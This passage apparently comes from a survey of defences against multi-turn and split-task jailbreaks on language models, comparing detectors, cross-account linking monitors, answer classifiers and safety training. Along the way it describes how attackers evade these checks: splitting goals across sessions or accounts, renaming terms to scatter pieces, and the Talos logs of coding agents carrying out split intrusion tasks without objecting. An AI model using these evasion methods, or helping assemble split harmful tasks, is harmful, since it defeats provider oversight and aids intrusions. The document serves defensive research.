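Two of the seven attack programs supplied no training data. They succeeded against TRACE 19% and 20% of the time, which is above the average for attacks on it but well below the 48% and 81% they reached without the defence. The same training cut the average attack success rate on another model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0% to 13.8%. The extra reasoning takes about 250 tokens on an ordinary harmless turn and 520 on an average attacking one, so users wait longer for each reply.

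The harmless requests in the table are single prompts, so they don't show how TRACE treats someone who asks five sensitive questions in a row. Miah and colleagues also report how often TRACE lists a sign of manipulation during whole conversations. The rate stayed near zero in harmless conversations, but in attacks it rose from 4% of first turns to 85% of seventh turns. Some of the rise may be another effect of conversation length. Many attack programs stop when they succeed, so the conversations that reach a seventh turn are disproportionately those in which TRACE has already been refusing.

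They also calculate how much each defence multiplies the attacker's cost per success. The largest multiplier, 122, is for an attack program called ICON. It achieved two of 120 goals (1.7%), so one success more or fewer would change the multiplier greatly.

### Combining scores without training

THRD needs no training data. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, wrote instructions for three language-model checks and a formula to combine them. The first check gives the current message a risk score *R* from 1 to 5. The second reads the history and decides whether the conversation as a whole looks malicious, and the third decides whether the target's last answer may have helped someone cause harm. The total is

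F = R + (1 − (R − 1) / 4) × Ω,

where Ω combines the history and answer checks from the previous turn and is zero if neither found a problem. A total of up to 2 leads to a normal answer, and one above 3.5 to a refusal. Anything in between gets a cautious answer.

Suppose both checks on the earlier conversation found a problem, making Ω equal to 2 (an invented value). A message with a risk score of 3 would get 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and THRD would refuse it. If neither check had found a problem, the same message would score 3 and get a cautious answer. History matters less as the message's risk score *R* rises, because a message with a score of 5 is alarming enough on its own.

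THRD adds a penalty if the total has not fallen over three turns. As written, this rule also penalises a conversation that stays equally harmless throughout. After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in that conversation.

Ma and colleagues removed parts of the system and ran X-Teaming against Llama 3 8B.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7% |
| Without the history and answer checks | 33.3% |
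| Without the history check | 26.1% |
| Without the current-message check | 25.4% |
| Without the answer check | 17.1% |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.2% |
| Full system | 1.6% |

The check on the current message, together with permanent refusal, prevented more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The other two checks stopped most of the rest. The first refusal came at the second turn or later in 71% to 82% of attacks, and by the third turn in almost all of them. X-Teaming attacks therefore become recognisable quite early, and a more patient attack could be much harder for THRD to catch.

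Shuffling the history had little effect on THRD's performance. Tempest's success rate rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. THRD seems to rely mostly on the content of earlier messages and only slightly on their order.

Its answer check works too late to enforce a closure point, because it examines an answer after the user has received it and affects only the next turn. Ma and colleagues argue that one partly helpful answer rarely completes an attack, but in the shop the catalogue entry does, so the other two checks would have to stop the attack.

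On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous (such as how to "kill" a computer process), THRD raised the refusal rate by 2.8 percentage points on both models, from 9.6% to 12.4% on one and from 16.0% to 18.8% on the other. These mistakes are more serious in a conversation because THRD's refusals are permanent. If 2.8% of harmless messages caused a refusal and the errors were independent, about 25% of ten-message conversations would lock the user out. Ordinary messages sound less dangerous than those in XSTest, so the real share should be smaller, but single-prompt tests can't measure it. THRD also takes about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single consumer graphics card, mostly to reread the history.

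### Attackers who respond to the detector

TurnGate faced the closest thing to an adaptive attacker. Shen and colleagues ran their attack program against the target and detector together. The program backtracked and tried another route whenever TurnGate blocked it, with five attempts allowed per round. The attack success rate was 26% after one round and just under 68% after five, which means a determined user would still usually succeed. If the rounds had been independent, the rate would have reached about 78%, so TurnGate held up slightly better over repeated rounds than its first-round result would predict.

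That test probably understates what a well-informed attacker could do, because the program had also generated TurnGate's training data and learned only from blocks and replies. A fair adaptive test requires an attacker who optimises against the detector's design, and the main experiments for the other detectors don't include one. Kuo and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see STREAM's workings. Miah and colleagues warn that someone who knows TRACE's 11 signs could write messages that avoid them, or try to manipulate its reasoning. Ma and colleagues expect attacks designed around THRD's instructions or scoring to weaken it.

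### Which results can be compared?

In the table, † marks a result that can't be compared with the other rows. The three unmarked rows all show X-Teaming's success rate before and after adding the defence, so you can roughly compare them.

| Detector | Main result | Effect on harmless use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | Catches 83% of attack conversations † | Flags about 3.5% of conversations |
| TurnGate | Blocks 82% of attacks at or before the closure point † | Blocks 16.6% of conversations that resemble attacks |
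| CRA-Net | ROC-AUC of 0.919 on attacks written by people † | Depends on the threshold |
| PsychoPass | ROC-AUC of 0.65–0.70 for successful against failed attacks † | Not part of the test |
| STREAM, on GPT-4.1 | 100% to 90% | MMLU accuracy falls by 4 points |
| TRACE, on Llama 3.1 8B | 91% to 21% | Refusals on single prompts barely change |
| THRD, on Llama 3 8B | 87% to 1.6% | Refuses about 3 points more of the single prompts in XSTest |

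Even the unmarked rows can't be used to rank the detectors. TRACE and THRD protected similar small models, but the researchers used different goals, attacker models and judges. STREAM protected a much larger model and could only warn it. Ma and colleagues compared THRD with defences designed for single messages, so their paper doesn't show how it compares with STREAM or DeepContext.

Several groups used the same families of guard models for comparison, and the results depended heavily on the test. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 99.8% of the attacks in MTID. It reduced the average attack success rate on GPT-4.1 by 6 points in tests by Kuo and colleagues, and a version adapted to conversations reduced the rate on Llama 3.1 by 20 points in tests by Miah and colleagues. Qwen3Guard's results varied even more. The 8-billion-parameter version caught 36% of the attacks in DeepContext's test and 21% of those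 in MTID, while a version less than a tenth of that size separated CoSafe's attacks from ShareGPT's harmless conversations almost perfectly.

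## What if the purpose is split across separate conversations?

In session splitting, an attacker divides one harmful goal among separate conversations or accounts and combines the answers elsewhere. A detector that examines a single conversation cannot catch this attack, even if it reads every turn.

Suppose a rival firm asks three employees to find out about the kitchen shop's spring kettle. The first asks the chatbot which kettles the shop will stop restocking, and when. The second asks which replacement filters are in stock and which kettles they fit, and learns the name of a filter that fits no kettle on sale. The next day, the third gives the filter's name and asks what size of kettle it would suit. The rival now knows roughly what is coming and when, and can write up the result without the chatbot's help.

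A detector could judge each conversation correctly from its text alone and still let all three through, because each contains one ordinary question. The last answer completes the secret only for someone who already has the other two answers, and nothing in the third conversation shows that the user does. TurnGate, which looks for the answer that completes the harm, would have no reason to block it.

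Some invented numbers show how linking conversations by account would help. Suppose the shop has 1,000 customers a day, of whom 1 in 20 asks about discontinued stock, 1 in 50 about which filters fit, and 1 in 100 about the size of kettle a filter suits. That makes 50, 20 and 10 such conversations a day, and 10,000 ways to pick one of each. Without linking the conversations, the shop can't tell which of those combinations, if any, belongs to a rival. But if the three questions were unrelated, only one customer in 100,000 would ask all three by chance, or about one every 100 days, so an account with all three would stand out.

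People with legitimate purposes also ask related questions. The customer with a worn filter might well ask all three, so linking the conversations reveals the pattern but doesn't establish why the person asked.

### Branching is easier to link

Branching also uses many conversations, but each one pursues the whole goal. In Tempest's tree search, the successful branch contains a complete attack, which a conversation-level detector might catch. Such a detector would miss the search itself, such as the dozen similar conversations that the program abandoned before one worked.

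Li and colleagues say that to detect branching, a defender has to connect conversations that share a target, a history or the feedback that guided the search. Branches often start with identical messages, so a simple text comparison could find many of them.

Split conversations may share little text, so to recognise them the defender needs the partial goals, the answers and some idea of how they fit together. Li and colleagues found three splitting methods. The first uses a program to divide a piece of code into functions and reassemble it, the second uses separate models to divide, answer and combine, and the third passes pieces through the files or other outputs of agents that use tools.

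### Attackers already do this

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's threat-intelligence group Talos, describes prompt logs that AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, had left on attackers' machines. Talos published the research on 4 August 2026, according to Mascellino's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (2026).

Talos found that splitting risky work across several sessions and files was an effective way to get past the models' safeguards. Its clearest example is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-in campaigns without human supervision. It divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

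Many of the attackers didn't need to split their purpose across conversations. One of the most common methods was claiming to own the equipment, which often worked without any further check. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the logs come from people who accidentally exposed them online, so more careful attackers are probably missing. The logs show that splitting happens and can work, but not how common it is.

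The best-known case is the espionage campaign GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and says the group targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the intrusion work.

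*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation in which an outside program split the work into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic later identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, but by then the attackers had made considerable use of the model.

### What an attacker gains

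A splitting attack usually needs two models. A weak model that refuses nothing divides the task and assembles the answers, while a stronger model with safeguards answers the pieces. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measure the benefit as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where *r_attack* is the share of harmful tasks *T* that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and *r_weak* is the share that the weak model completes alone. A test has to use tasks that the weak model can't do, or the strong model's help makes no difference. From 4,800 generated candidates, the researchers kept 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and several strong models without such training answered identically. They also kept some questions on computer security.

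The table shows the share of the biology questions answered correctly, with up to 12 calls to the strong model for each question.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Split into smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |

Splitting helped most against the models that refused most. Gemini answered many of the questions when asked directly, and Crescendo did slightly better against it. Even GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions, so it didn't treat them all as harmless. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing would get some of them right, and 50.6% therefore overstates how often the attack really found the answer.

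*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that carry out tasks. Its benchmark has 253 harmful tasks, each divided into about six subtasks. The researchers showed each subtask on its own to three guard models to check that it looked harmless. A detector that can't link the subtasks should therefore do badly on this benchmark.

### When the pieces stay in one conversation

Detection is much easier if the attacker sends all the pieces in one conversation. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset of such attacks and a monitor that rereads the requests as they accumulate. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi turned 582 of the dataset's attacks and 583 harmless counterparts into full conversations with an agent. The attacks had 3 to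 13 requests, with a median of 7.

They also marked a "harm window" in each attack. It opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. Each monitor in the table could flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor judges | Attacks flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, read alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
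| All the requests together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's current action, with the full history | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another model picks from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| User and tool messages, with one of Chen and colleagues' prompts | 94.9% | 26.1% |

Most monitors found nearly all the attacks, but usually flagged them too early, often at a preparatory step that did no direct harm. Reading one message alone was enough to flag 78.4% of attacks, which means many of the pieces can't have been innocent by themselves. The window figures are somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold after seeing the results. Setting it beforehand lowered the figures by about 12 points on average for the same model.

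A false-alarm rate of 10% would also be far too high for most services. Most versions of one kind of monitor, which judged the agent's actions, still flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A provider that counted such flags against an account would often penalise users for help the agent had refused to give.

### Following one account

To connect the three shop conversations, a provider needs a shared identifier, such as an account, and a stored history of the questions and answers. It can't reread everything each time, so it also needs a summary that preserves the partial goals. Finally, it needs a rule for deciding when those goals are harmful in combination.

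The rule can fail if the summary keeps too little information. Under the earlier disclosure score, revealing one of the kettle's four secret facts scores 1/16 and revealing three scores 9/16. If the three conversations each reveal a different fact, adding their scores gives only 3/16. A provider that stored only the scores couldn't tell whether the conversations had revealed three different facts or the same fact three times.

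Brown and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of memory for each account. The first kept the most recent messages. It worked when about half of them were harmful, but an attacker could defeat it by sending many harmless messages between the harmful ones. The second gave every message a suspicion score and kept the 30 highest-scoring ones, however old they were. A language model then read those messages together and decided whether the user was harmful.

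Suppose an account sends 400 messages, 20 of which belong to an attack. The last 50 messages would include two or three of the 20 on average, while the second memory could keep all of them. But if a tenth of the 380 harmless messages scored higher than the attack messages, those 38 would fill the memory and push out every attack message. Questions as ordinary as the one about filters might never be stored.

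With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this memory raised the ROC-AUC from 0.71 for separate messages to 0.86 for users. A version of Llama Guard trained on the attacks improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Large numbers of harmless messages still raised the false-alarm rate considerably for every detector tested. The users were also artificial, assembled from samples of harmful and harmless questions.

### Linking accounts by what they ask

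An attacker who uses a new account for each piece defeats any memory that covers one account. The 2026 study led by the same researcher, Davis Brown, tries to link conversations by their content instead:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The software turns the request and its context into a list of numbers, *e*, and finds the most similar existing group of conversations, j* = argmaxⱼ ⟨e, cⱼ⟩, where *cⱼ* is the centre of group *j*. If none is similar enough, it starts a new group.
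3. Each group keeps its most suspicious entries, whichever accounts they came from.
4. If the new request is suspicious enough, or the group's highest scores add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related entries together and decides whether to allow the request.

Comparing a request with the centres of the groups takes much less computation than comparing it with every past conversation. About 99% of requests take almost no longer than with the ordinary monitor.

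Brown and colleagues built an attack in which gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, divided hacking exercises among GPT-5.2 agents and described each piece as routine engineering. gpt-oss-120b solved none of the harder exercises alone, but 36.7–40.0% of them with the agents' help. At a modest false-alarm rate, an ordinary monitor caught almost every attack split within one conversation, but only 20% of those split across accounts.

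They then hid 50 such attacks in a simulated stream of ordinary traffic.

| Harmless conversations for each attacking one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With linking | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With linking | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The ordinary monitor does much better here than its earlier 20%, but this test counts an attack as caught if the monitor refuses any one of the attack's requests. Linking helped at both levels of traffic. With only 50 attacks, however, an 11-point gap is a difference of about five or six attacks.

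The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. In a stream of 272 attacking conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, refusing 1.47% of the harmless conversations would interrupt about 400 of them. Attacks are probably much rarer than that in real traffic, and Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of linking narrows as the harmless traffic grows very large.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that renaming files or using different vocabulary could scatter the pieces of one attack among several groups, so the researchers had the monitor check several related groups at once. The researchers say an attacker who works hard to disguise the pieces can still get some through.

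The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers hadn't expected. People attempting them reused variants of the same message in different accounts, so their attempts ended up in the same groups. Branching produces this kind of repetition, which leaves more evidence than good splitting does. In the shop example, the rival's questions would join a group of hundreds of ordinary questions about kettles, all with scores near zero, and nothing would prompt the monitor to examine them.

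### The price of linking

Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor is a "surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Linking conversations extends that surveillance to ones that users may think of as separate. A memory that keeps only someone's 30 most suspicious messages stores less about them, but it also gives an unfair picture of a novelist or a nurse. If a provider links conversations by content, it could also refuse one person's request partly because of what strangers had asked.

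Deleting chats protects privacy but also removes the evidence of an attack spread across them. If the shop promised to delete every chat after 30 days, the rival could ask one question every five weeks, and the shop would never hold two of them at once. The shop could keep short summaries for longer, but summaries that record partial goals would still reveal what people were trying to find out, and customers could reasonably feel that the shop had broken its promise.

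Accounts don't always correspond to individual people either. A family may share one, and a business may send all its customers' messages to a model provider through a single account. The provider of the kitchen shop's model would see all three kettle questions in the shop's account every day, from dozens of unconnected customers. Only the shop could tell which questions came from the same customer, so it might have to link the conversations itself.

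Providers do act against accounts. Anthropic has a Threat Intelligence team that investigates misuse and works with the staff who build its safeguards. After GTG-1002, Anthropic banned the accounts involved, added classifiers, and shared its findings with government agencies and other companies, according to the National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. OpenAI says it reserves its strictest treatment for suspicious accounts.

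Account history could also help harmless users whose work looks suspicious. According to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*, the main cloud model that Hugging Face used during a breach in July 2026 refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the company's response. A provider that knew the account belonged to a security team might have allowed the request. But a week of such requests could equally look like a split attack, especially if the monitoring system keeps only the most alarming requests.

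Identity checks would make it harder to open many accounts, though they would also exclude people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. They wouldn't stop the rival from sending each question to a different provider. To catch that, competing companies would have to share information about their users during the attack, a much larger step than sharing findings after an investigation.

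A provider also cannot monitor a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. In the studies above, that model could do the most revealing work, dividing the goal and assembling the answers, and the provider would receive only the separate pieces. Talos also found attackers who switched to an uncensored model when another refused. Linking conversations therefore protects only against tasks that still need a monitored model, because providers receive nothing if an unmonitored model does the whole job.

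## Can a defence do without inferring intent?

A defence could ignore the user's intent and judge each answer before the user sees it. Intent is hidden and easy to fake, but the company running a chatbot can read every answer before delivering it. Even an attacker who writes exactly like a harmless user needs the answer to contain something useful.

A rule about answers is also easier to check. If the kitchen shop forbids its chatbot to describe the spring kettle, anyone with access to the stock system can see whether an answer broke the rule, whereas nobody can check whether the shop guessed a customer's motives correctly. The shop also doesn't have to store last month's questions or treat the customer with a worn filter as a suspect. It avoids refusals that protect nothing, like most of those that Guida and colleagues recorded when they tested their Cognitive Firewall against Crescendo.

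### Reading an answer together with its question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains classifiers on artificial examples based on a "constitution", written rules about what the model may and may not provide.

Anthropic's previous version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and each missed harmful content that was recognizable only when the prompt and answer were read together. Suppose a customer tells the shop's chatbot to call any unreleased kettle "the teapot". A classifier that reads only the answer sees a harmless description of a teapot. Red teamers got past the old system with substitutions like this and by scattering pieces of a request through a longer text. These disguises also make the model less capable.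 Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one disguise and to 32% under another.

The replacement, called an exchange classifier, reads the prompt and then keeps checking the answer as the model writes it. It uses the conversation to interpret the answer, and doesn't need to infer why the user wants it.

Running a capable classifier over every answer raised the computing cost by half, so the final system works in stages:

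1. A linear probe scores every answer. It computes a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already produced while writing, which costs almost nothing extra.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, as it does for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
3. The system combines the two as 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score, and uses the result to decide whether to block the answer.

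Training the probe raises a problem that also affects conversation-level detectors. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but two answers can share a harmless first paragraph before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token *t* by

wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ / τ),

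where *zₜ* is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and *τ* controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. A low score during a harmless opening then counts for almost nothing, even if the exchange later turns harmful. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily.

### Thirteen jailbreaks, then two, five and one

Anthropic paid red teamers up to $35,000 to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

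| System | Computing cost, compared with the previous version | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses much less compute. The paper's "40x" reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive of the four, but the reduction is still nearly 29-fold relative to the previous version.

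The evidence on robustness is weaker. The three newer systems together had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the previous version's rate. The ranking among the three depends on counts of only two, five and one vulnerabilities. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one in that many attempts doesn't show an improvement. Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the protected model between some of the campaigns.

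In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, nobody found a strategy that got the final system to answer all eight questions. The paid participants hadn't found one for the two-stage system either, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The results also don't separate multi-turn attacks from single messages, so they can't show how well the classifiers handle gradual escalation.

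Anthropic measured the refusal rate by running the final system silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been real attacks, so the false-alarm rate per query is at most 0.05%. A biologist is probably more likely to be refused than someone asking for recipes, because the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

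### Harmless pieces and knowledge with two uses

Judging answers works less well when no single answer breaks a rule. For example, a classifier looking for descriptions of the spring kettle would pass the answer about the filter that fits nothing on sale. Reading the whole conversation helps if the attacker asks for the final description in that same conversation. TurnGate can stop the answer that completes the harm in this way. Reading the whole conversation doesn't help if the attacker splits the requests across separate sessions.

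The shop could forbid more answers, including any mention of filters for unreleased products. It would then have to find every fact from which a customer could deduce the kettle, and that list might include facts that ordinary customers need.

Knowledge with both good and bad uses is even harder to handle, because a classifier that ignores purpose has to treat a nurse and a poisoner alike when both ask about a safe dose. The company that writes the classifier's rules still has to consider intent, but it does so once for all its users, by weighing the likely misuse against the harm of refusing everyone else.

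That trade-off is reasonable for weapons capable of mass killing, because the possible harm is enormous and few people have a good reason to ask a public chatbot for detailed instructions. It is harder to justify in computer security, where defenders and attackers often need the same analysis. Anthropic tested this approach on the kind of subject that suits it best, and a similar classifier for hacking would probably refuse many more legitimate users or let more attacks through.

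### Training the model on multi-turn attacks

A developer can also train the target model itself to refuse, with no separate check. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) released their attack program's conversations as a training set called XGuard-Train. It has 30,000 conversations based on 10,000 harmful goals, about 20 times as many as the largest earlier set, SafeMTData, which came from the ActorAttack project. They report that models trained on 14,000 XGuard-Train conversations resisted multi-turn attacks 28.3% better than models trained on SafeMTData, and kept their general abilities on a range of benchmarks.

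Most such training teaches the model to refuse once the conversation turns harmful. He and colleagues wanted it to respond more carefully before then. They ran their trained attacker, TRACE, on 5,000 harmful requests and collected 4,464 successful conversations. They used TRACE's turn-removal test to find the earlier turns that each attack depended on. They then sorted the turns into two groups and had a language model rewrite the answers:

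- For about 2,200 "latent-risk" turns, where the answer was harmless in itself but helped the attack later, the new answer stays useful but is narrower and states what the information is for.
- For about 4,800 "direct-harm" turns, including the last turn of each attack, the new answer refuses and offers a safe alternative.

In the shop, the chatbot would still answer the question about filters, but would list only those for kettles on sale. It would refuse to write the catalogue entry.

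The training method, direct preference optimisation, shows the model both versions. If *c* is the conversation so far, *y⁺* the rewritten answer and *y⁻* the original, it minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|c)/π₀(y⁺|c) − log π(y⁻|c)/π₀(y⁻|c) ] ).

*π* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, *π₀* is the probability before training, *σ* is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *β* sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the probability of the rewritten answer rises relative to that of the original, compared with their ratio before training.

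This approach doesn't really avoid inferring intent. The model that rewrote the latent-risk answers had the attacker's goal in its instructions and could use it to choose which details to leave out. The trained model won't have that goal, so it has to learn from the examples which harmless-looking questions tend to lead to harm. That still requires guessing the user's purpose, and nobody can inspect the guess because it is stored inside the model.

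He and colleagues tested the training on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. MUSE-A is another attack program, and MUSE-D is a training set built from its conversations. The first three columns show attack success on 159 goals, and the last two show accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Training | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | TRACE | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
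| None | 47.2% | 51.6% | 87.8% | 86.5% | 34.2% |
| SafeMTData | 3.1% | 9.4% | 28.3% | 81.0% | 32.6% |
| MUSE-D | 30.8% | 6.3% | 50.9% | 82.5% | 32.8% |
| TRACE, direct-harm turns only | 17.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% | 83.5% | 32.0% |
| TRACE, both kinds of turn | 15.7% | 1.9% | 9.4% | 84.5% | 35.6% |

Training on both kinds of turn cut the average success rate of the three attacks from 62% to 9%. (The paper gives the first average as 58.6%, which doesn't match its columns.) It lowered the mathematics score by two points, a smaller drop than the other training sets caused, and didn't change the score on a broad test of general knowledge.

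But the latent-risk turns, the new idea in the experiment, made almost no difference to security. Across the three attacks, the model trained without them failed on 46 of 477 attempts and the model trained with them on 43. The turns may have helped preserve general ability, although the gain in science is small enough to be due to chance. The tests measured attack success and exam-style accuracy, not how often the model refuses or waters down its answers in harmless conversations, so they don't directly test the claim by He and colleagues that the training also avoids unnecessary refusals.

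### Does the protection extend to new attacks?

In that table, every training set lowered the success rate of every attack, including attacks that had supplied none of its data. The reductions varied widely, with MUSE-D cutting MUSE-A's success rate by nearly nine-tenths but ActorAttack's by only a third. The gains don't always carry over to single-message attacks. Training on SafeMTData raised the success rate of one set of single-message jailbreaks from 36% to 42%.

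Rahman and colleagues found a much worse failure when they trained Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData.

| Attack | Before training | After training on SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 79.0% | 21.4% |
| Crescendo | 60.0% | 12.0% |
| X-Teaming | 85.5% | 91.8% |

A developer who tested the trained model on only the first two attacks would have thought it fairly safe. X-Teaming plans and rewrites its attacks, so it could search for weaknesses that the training had missed. Rahman and colleagues also chose X-Teaming's settings by testing it on a model trained this way, which may explain why its success rate went up. This makes the result more relevant to a real defence, because an attacker can also practise on a released model.

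The same may be true of XGuard-Train. Miah and colleagues tested several defences against seven attack programs. Attacks on X-Guard, a model that X-Teaming's developers fine-tuned on multi-turn attacks, succeeded at least 31% of the time on average. The average was 14.5% against Miah and colleagues' own defence, which writes out its reasoning about the user's purpose. This defence also stayed fairly effective against the two programs missing from its training data. However, the two defences were trained on different conversations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

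### Misleading the attacker

An attacker learns from a refusal that the last message failed, and most attack programs use that signal to choose the next one. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to make that signal unreliable by having four language-model agents handle a suspicious conversation. One delays and gives vague replies, another writes answers that look like progress but contain nothing useful, a third records the attacker's tactics, and a fourth coordinates the rest.

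The defence was tested on 100 attack conversations with four older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Attacks succeeded 6% to 14% of the time against it, depending on the model, and 11% to 26% of the time against the best competing defence for each model. In 53% to 67% of conversations, at least one answer counted as misleading. That measure is loose because it includes any answer that a judge scored 2 out of 5, and a mildly evasive answer could get the same score as a deliberate decoy.

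Li and colleagues also report that HoneyTrap wastes attackers' resources, increasing token use by an average of 149% over other defences. This could discourage a person typing by hand, but it matters less when the attack is automated. An attack that costs six cents would cost 15, and the defender pays to generate the decoys. A better argument for misdirection is that an attacking program may count a decoy as a success and stop. An attacker who suspects this can check the answer with another model. Li and colleagues' "adaptive" test doesn't cover such an attacker, because it consists of carefully written single prompts.

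Wrongly suspecting a user does more harm when the defence gives a plausible but empty answer than when it refuses. A customer who gets a refusal knows to ask someone else. If HoneyTrap misjudged the customer with the worn filter, the chatbot might confidently give a useless description of the part, and the customer could buy the wrong one. A nurse who received such an answer about a dose could do far more damage.

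Li and colleagues' own example shows how easily this could happen. HoneyTrap's estimate of malice rose from 9% to 34% to 55% over three questions about whether politicians should be accountable, whether anyone should investigate substance abuse among leaders, and what history shows about impaired leaders. The questions come from an attack script, but a politics student could ask all three. The test of harmless use consisted of 100 ordinary dialogues on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, so it barely covers the people most at risk.

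If the detector in the earlier example triggered decoys instead of refusals, it would deceive more than 100 harmless people for every attacker, because attacks are so rare and its false-alarm rate is 1%. Misdirection is defensible only where the evidence is already very strong, such as when investigators have linked an account to an attack.

### Combining the three approaches

Each approach relies on different evidence, so each fails in different places.

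| Approach | What it catches | What it misses | Who pays for its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the answer in context | Forbidden content, whatever the user claims | Harmless pieces that someone combines elsewhere | People with a good reason to need forbidden content |
| Training the model | Attacks similar to those in the training data | Attacks that search for what the training left out | Anyone who gets a narrower answer or a less capable model |
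| Tracking intent | Suspicious combinations of ordinary questions | Attackers who write like harmless users | People whose questions resemble an attack |

How a company combines the layers matters as much as which ones it chooses. Suppose two independent checks each miss 30% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless conversations. If either can block a conversation, together they miss 9% of attacks and flag about 2% of harmless conversations. If both must agree, they miss 51% of attacks and flag 0.01% of harmless conversations. Anthropic's final system is closer to the second arrangement, but it avoids most of the extra misses by setting the probe's threshold low, so that the probe forwards anything slightly suspicious to the next check.

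A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. This suggests that a company should pair checks that use different evidence rather than simply buy a second guard model.

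Guida and colleagues compared the Cognitive Firewall, in which any one of four gates can block a conversation, with guard models that check each message and answer separately.

| Defence | ActorAttack success | Success of human-written attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 74% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 36% | 38% | 3% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20% | 26% | 21% |
| Cognitive Firewall | 2% | 14% | 8% |

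With 50 conversations in each attack test, the layered system's lead against ActorAttack is too large to be luck. Chance could explain its lead on the human-written attacks, seven of which succeeded against it and 13 against Granite Guardian. The 8% false-alarm figure also leaves out any mistakes by the gate that checks for escalation, because the harmless prompts were single messages and that gate never acts on a first message.

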